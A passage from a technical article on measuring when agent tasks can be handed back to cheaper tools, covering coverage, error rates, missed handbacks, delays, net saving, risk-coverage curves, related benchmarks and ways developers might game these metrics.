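| Withdrawal delay | Requests between a change that breaks the tool and its withdrawal | Proposed, adapted from drift detection |
| Net saving | T(a − r − u) − C | Proposed, extending the break-even count |

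The two established measures come from research on selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer. One is selective risk, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines as the error rate among the cases the model answers.

The rate of missed handbacks is the share of requests the tool would get right that the guard keeps from it. To estimate this rate, a developer has to run the tool on a sample of the kept requests, without letting it act, and compare its results with correct answers. The target is above zero because the tool will sometimes be right by luck on requests that should be kept from it.

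Both delays are counted in requests because each request during a handback delay uses an agent run, and each one during a withdrawal delay may produce an error. A handback delay can't be zero, since the gate needs some runs as evidence. If nobody has withdrawn a broken tool by the end of a study, the researchers should record the delay as at least the number of requests since it broke. Leaving such tools out would make the average delay look shorter than it was.

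*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the closest published measure of withdrawal delay. Its benchmark tests whether agents correct their saved notes after an environment changes. If n tasks follow a change and the notes are first right again after task k, the score is 100(n − k + 1)/n. The score therefore depends on the number of tasks as well as the delay. An agent that recovers after the second task scores 75 if four tasks follow the change and 94 if sixteen do. A plain count of requests would give the same delay in both cases.

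To calculate the net saving, we should include failed builds and reviewers' time in C, and the guard and audits in u. The formula leaves out harm from errors, which depends on how the general system would have handled the same requests.

### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 requests arrive and the tool handles 7,000, a coverage of 70 percent. It gets 140 wrong, an error rate of 2 percent. With this many requests the estimate is fairly precise, with a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 2.3 percent.

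The tool would have got 1,140 of the other 3,000 requests right. With the 6,860 it did get right, it could have handled 8,000 requests, so the guard missed 14.25 percent of them (1,140 / 8,000). The guard correctly kept the remaining 1,860 from the tool. Without a guard, the tool would have got 2,000 of the 10,000 requests wrong.

Suppose an agent run costs 5 cents, a tool run costs 0.1 cents plus 0.9 cents in upkeep, and the tool cost $150 to build. Replacing an agent run with a tool run then saves 4 cents, so the net saving is 7,000 × $0.04 − $150, or $130. Handing back the 1,140 missed requests as well would have saved another $45.60.

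These numbers do not show whether the handback did any harm. Suppose the general system, tested on all 10,000 requests, gets 300 wrong, including 230 of the 3,000 harder requests that the guard kept from the tool. On the 7,000 that the tool took, the general system makes only 70 errors, half as many as the tool. Comparing the tool's 2 percent error rate with the general system's 3 percent on all requests hides this difference, because the tool handled only the easier requests. If each of the 70 extra errors costs more than $1.86, the handback has lost money overall.

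A paired comparison runs both systems on the same requests and sorts the results.

| | General system right | General system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 6,840 | 20 |
| Tool wrong | 90 | 50 |

The handback caused 90 errors and prevented 20. The net increase is the same 70 as before, but the separate counts matter because the errors may not be equally serious. If both systems had made 140 errors, their error rates would have been identical even if they had failed on entirely different requests. The handback would then have harmed 140 people and helped 140 others, which would be a worse outcome overall if the new errors were wrong payments and the old ones were misspelt names.

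*Agent Skills Under Change* (Yuan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares two formats for editing an agent's stored skills. With one model, the new format passed 55 of 64 checks and the old one passed 49. The net gain of six is the difference between the 14 checks that only the new format passed and the eight that only the old one passed.

Pairing also reduces the work of checking. To compare the two systems, a person only has to look at the requests on which their answers differ, at most 160 of the 7,000 in the example. Checking only those requests isn't enough to find the tool's own error rate, however. If both systems gave the same wrong answer on the 50 requests they both failed, the person would find only 90 of the tool's 140 errors. Checking a random sample of the matching answers would give an estimate of the rest.

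Small audits can easily be inconclusive. An audit of 350 of the 7,000 requests would find, on average, 4.5 errors that the handback caused and one that it prevented. Even if the two systems were equally good, an audit that found six such errors would have an 11 percent chance of showing that the handback caused at least five of them.

### The curve of error against coverage

Each threshold for a guard gives a different coverage and error rate. To plot error rate against coverage, a researcher ranks the requests from highest to lowest by the guard's confidence, then calculates the error rate among the top 1 percent, the top 2 percent and so on. In the worked example, the error rate is 2 percent at 70 percent coverage and 20 percent at full coverage. A perfect guard would allow 80 percent coverage without an error, while one that ranked requests at random would give an error rate of about 20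 percent at every coverage.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. This area is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets it as the error to expect if somebody picked the coverage at random, but no developer would choose a guard's threshold that way.

More seriously, Traub and colleagues found that a few confident errors can dominate the area. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all requests instead of only the accepted ones. The area under the resulting curve, AUGRC, is the rate of silent errors averaged over all thresholds. An example with ten requests, one of which the tool gets wrong, shows the difference.

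| Where the guard ranks the error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most trusted) | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 9th | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10th (least trusted) | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving the error from first to second place lowers AURC by 0.1, about nine times as much as moving it from ninth to tenth. Either move lowers AUGRC by 0.01. In tests by Traub and colleagues, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scoring methods on five of six datasets.

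*One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that when two guards score the same tool's answers, AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as AUROC, an older measure of how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one. Reporting both therefore adds no evidence. A guard that is better over the whole curve can still be worse at the threshold in use. In one of the paper's comparisons, one score was ahead over the whole curve and the other was ahead by 8.2 percentage points at the chosen threshold, although the evidence was too weak to settle which was better.

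AURCs from different studies are hard to compare. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce an AURC from an earlier paper that didn't state its coverage range. For a model that is right 63 percent of the time, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.01 if the curve stops at 73.7 percent coverage and about 0.08 if it continues to 100 percent. AURC also depends on the tool's overall error rate, so a guard for an easy task can have a lower AURC than a much better guard for a hard one.

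For a handback, coverage at a fixed error limit is usually more useful than the area under a curve. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies this measure to identifying molecules. The user sets a maximum error rate and a confidence level, and an algorithm finds a threshold that meets both. Coverage is the share of cases that the system can then answer. In the worked example, at 95 percent confidence, the tool could keep its 70 percent coverage with an error limit of 2.5 percent, but would have to answer fewer cases with a limit of 2 percent. Some guards, such as a schema check that only accepts or rejects, have no curve. They have one coverage and one error rate, and a developer can report both.

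### What AUTO-BENCH measures

AUTO-BENCH, which Jaber and Jaber built to test their compiler, is the closest thing to a standard test of handbacks. It makes four measurements:

- how the cost per task changes as the system gains experience
- the share of the agent's steps that give identical output when repeated
- how much the tools save, counting only those that match the agent closely enough to pass the gate
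- how well the guards separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones

Its protocol is stricter than most. Jaber and Jaber fixed the thresholds, the inputs and the schedule of changes in advance, and they count a refusal to build a tool as a result. Each figure comes with a saved run, a spending record or a data file. They also logged five departures from the protocol. Anyone can repeat the whole benchmark for less than a dollar.

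Net saving corresponds roughly to the first and third measurements, although AUTO-BENCH leaves out people's time. Missed handbacks and the error rate measure the same things as its guard test, which used only ten inputs per tool. AUTO-BENCH has no equivalent of withdrawal delay. Its stream adds new kinds of ticket, but the right answer to an old ticket never changes, so a working tool never breaks.

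The stream also provides no paired comparison, because Jaber and Jaber did not run the agent on all 300 tickets. They estimated what that would have cost, using the average price of a call for 218 of them. This is reasonable for costs, but it doesn't show which tickets the agent would have got right.

### A longer test with hidden changes

Other recent benchmarks have some of the missing parts. ReScopeBench, by Huang and colleagues, makes 26 unannounced changes over 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, and fixed programs grade the results. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 74.0 over all tasks but 39.1 on the first task after each change. Those tasks may have been harder, which would explain some of the gap. The tasks come in streams of only 16 to 32, too few for many tools to break even. The benchmark also tests an agent's notes rather than programs that run without the agent.

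Yuan and colleagues match each change with tasks it affects and tasks that should keep working, so a repair that breaks something else doesn't count as a success. They also tested their grader, which caught all 48 faults they planted and passed all 48 matching fault-free cases. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) changes a website but keeps the user's goal, the items involved, the available functions and the definition of success the same. Any new failure is then more likely to come from the change than from a harder task.

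A test of handbacks could combine these features in one stream of 10,000 requests. It might contain 20 tasks with 500 requests each, in mixed order and varied wording:

- Twelve tasks are stable from the start, although some have rare branches.
- Four start with a procedure that varies and settle at a point that only the organisers know, which makes it possible to measure handback delay.
- Four look regular but need fresh judgement every time, such as answering customers' complaints. The general system should keep these throughout.

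With 500 requests per task, a test can include the 299 failure-free runs needed to put the failure rate below 1 percent and still introduce a change afterwards. Some changes should come earlier, so that developers can't simply wait for the 300th request.

The hidden changes should differ in how easy they are to notice. One might make a tool stop with an error, another might swap two columns so that the tool keeps running with the wrong values, and a third might change only the right answer, as when a shop shortens its return period. A few should be harmless, such as a new button colour, so that withdrawing the tool would be a mistake.

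Correct answers should come from the state of the simulated apps or from people who know the rules, never from the general system, or the test would measure only how closely the tools match that system. Several people could grade each reply to a complaint without knowing which system wrote it. Before the test, the organisers should check the grading by running a tool they know works and several they have deliberately broken.

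For the paired comparison, the general system should also handle all 10,000 requests by itself, which would cost $500 at 5 cents a request. Each request should start from the same state in both runs, because otherwise an early action could change later tasks. But resetting the state also removes any lasting damage, so the organisers should add a run without resets. In one experiment by Yuan and colleagues, a method failed 8 of 64 checks, all because of a single bad edit that it carried forward.

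The final score should penalize errors, and penalize silent errors more than those the system reports. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) shows how much a penalty can change a ranking. It gives one point for a right answer or a justified refusal, subtracts two for a needless refusal, and penalizes each wrong answer according to its likely consequences. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 percent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But it refused fewer of the questions it should have refused, and it scored lower overall, with 0.73 compared with 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

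Language models judged how serious each error in UtilityBench would be, and people checked some of those judgements. Different judges could have set different penalties, so a test of handbacks should report its results at several penalty levels. In the worked example, the handback saves a net $60 if each extra error costs $1 but loses $570 if each costs $10. The test should also count handbacks of the four judgement tasks separately, even when the tool happened to give a good answer.

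### How people could game the measures

A developer can improve any one of these measures without improving the handback. Doing so usually makes another measure worse, so developers should publish the measures together.

| Measure | Easy way to improve it | What exposes the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Send every request to the tool | Error among handed-back requests |
| Error among handed-back requests | Send only the easiest requests | Missed handbacks |
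| Missed handbacks | Build a tool that can do very little | Coverage |
| Handback delay | Hand every task back after one run | Handbacks of judgement tasks |
| Withdrawal delay | Withdraw the tool at every odd result | Net saving |
| Net saving | Use a cheap tool that makes more errors | Paired comparison |

In the worked example, a guard that accepted only 1,000 requests, all of which the tool got right, would cut the error rate from 2 percent to zero but raise missed handbacks from 14.25 to 87.5 percent (7,000 / 8,000). A tool that could do only those 1,000 requests, and took them all, would have no errors and no missed handbacks, but only 10 percent coverage.

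Some tricks change the cost accounting rather than the tool, and no second measure will reveal them. A developer can compare the tool with an unusually expensive agent, leave failed builds out of C, or ignore the discount for cached text. The comparison should use the agent the user would otherwise have run. Publishing token counts alongside prices also helps, because others can then recalculate the costs.

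Developers can also lower the reported error rate by leaving out results that are hard to grade. Yuan and colleagues count an unresolved check as a failure in their main measure of success. For some results, they also give a range that counts every unknown as a failure at one end and a success at the other. In the worked example, if the tool's 7,000 results included 200 with no verdict in addition to the 140 known errors, its error rate would be between 2 and 4.9 percent.
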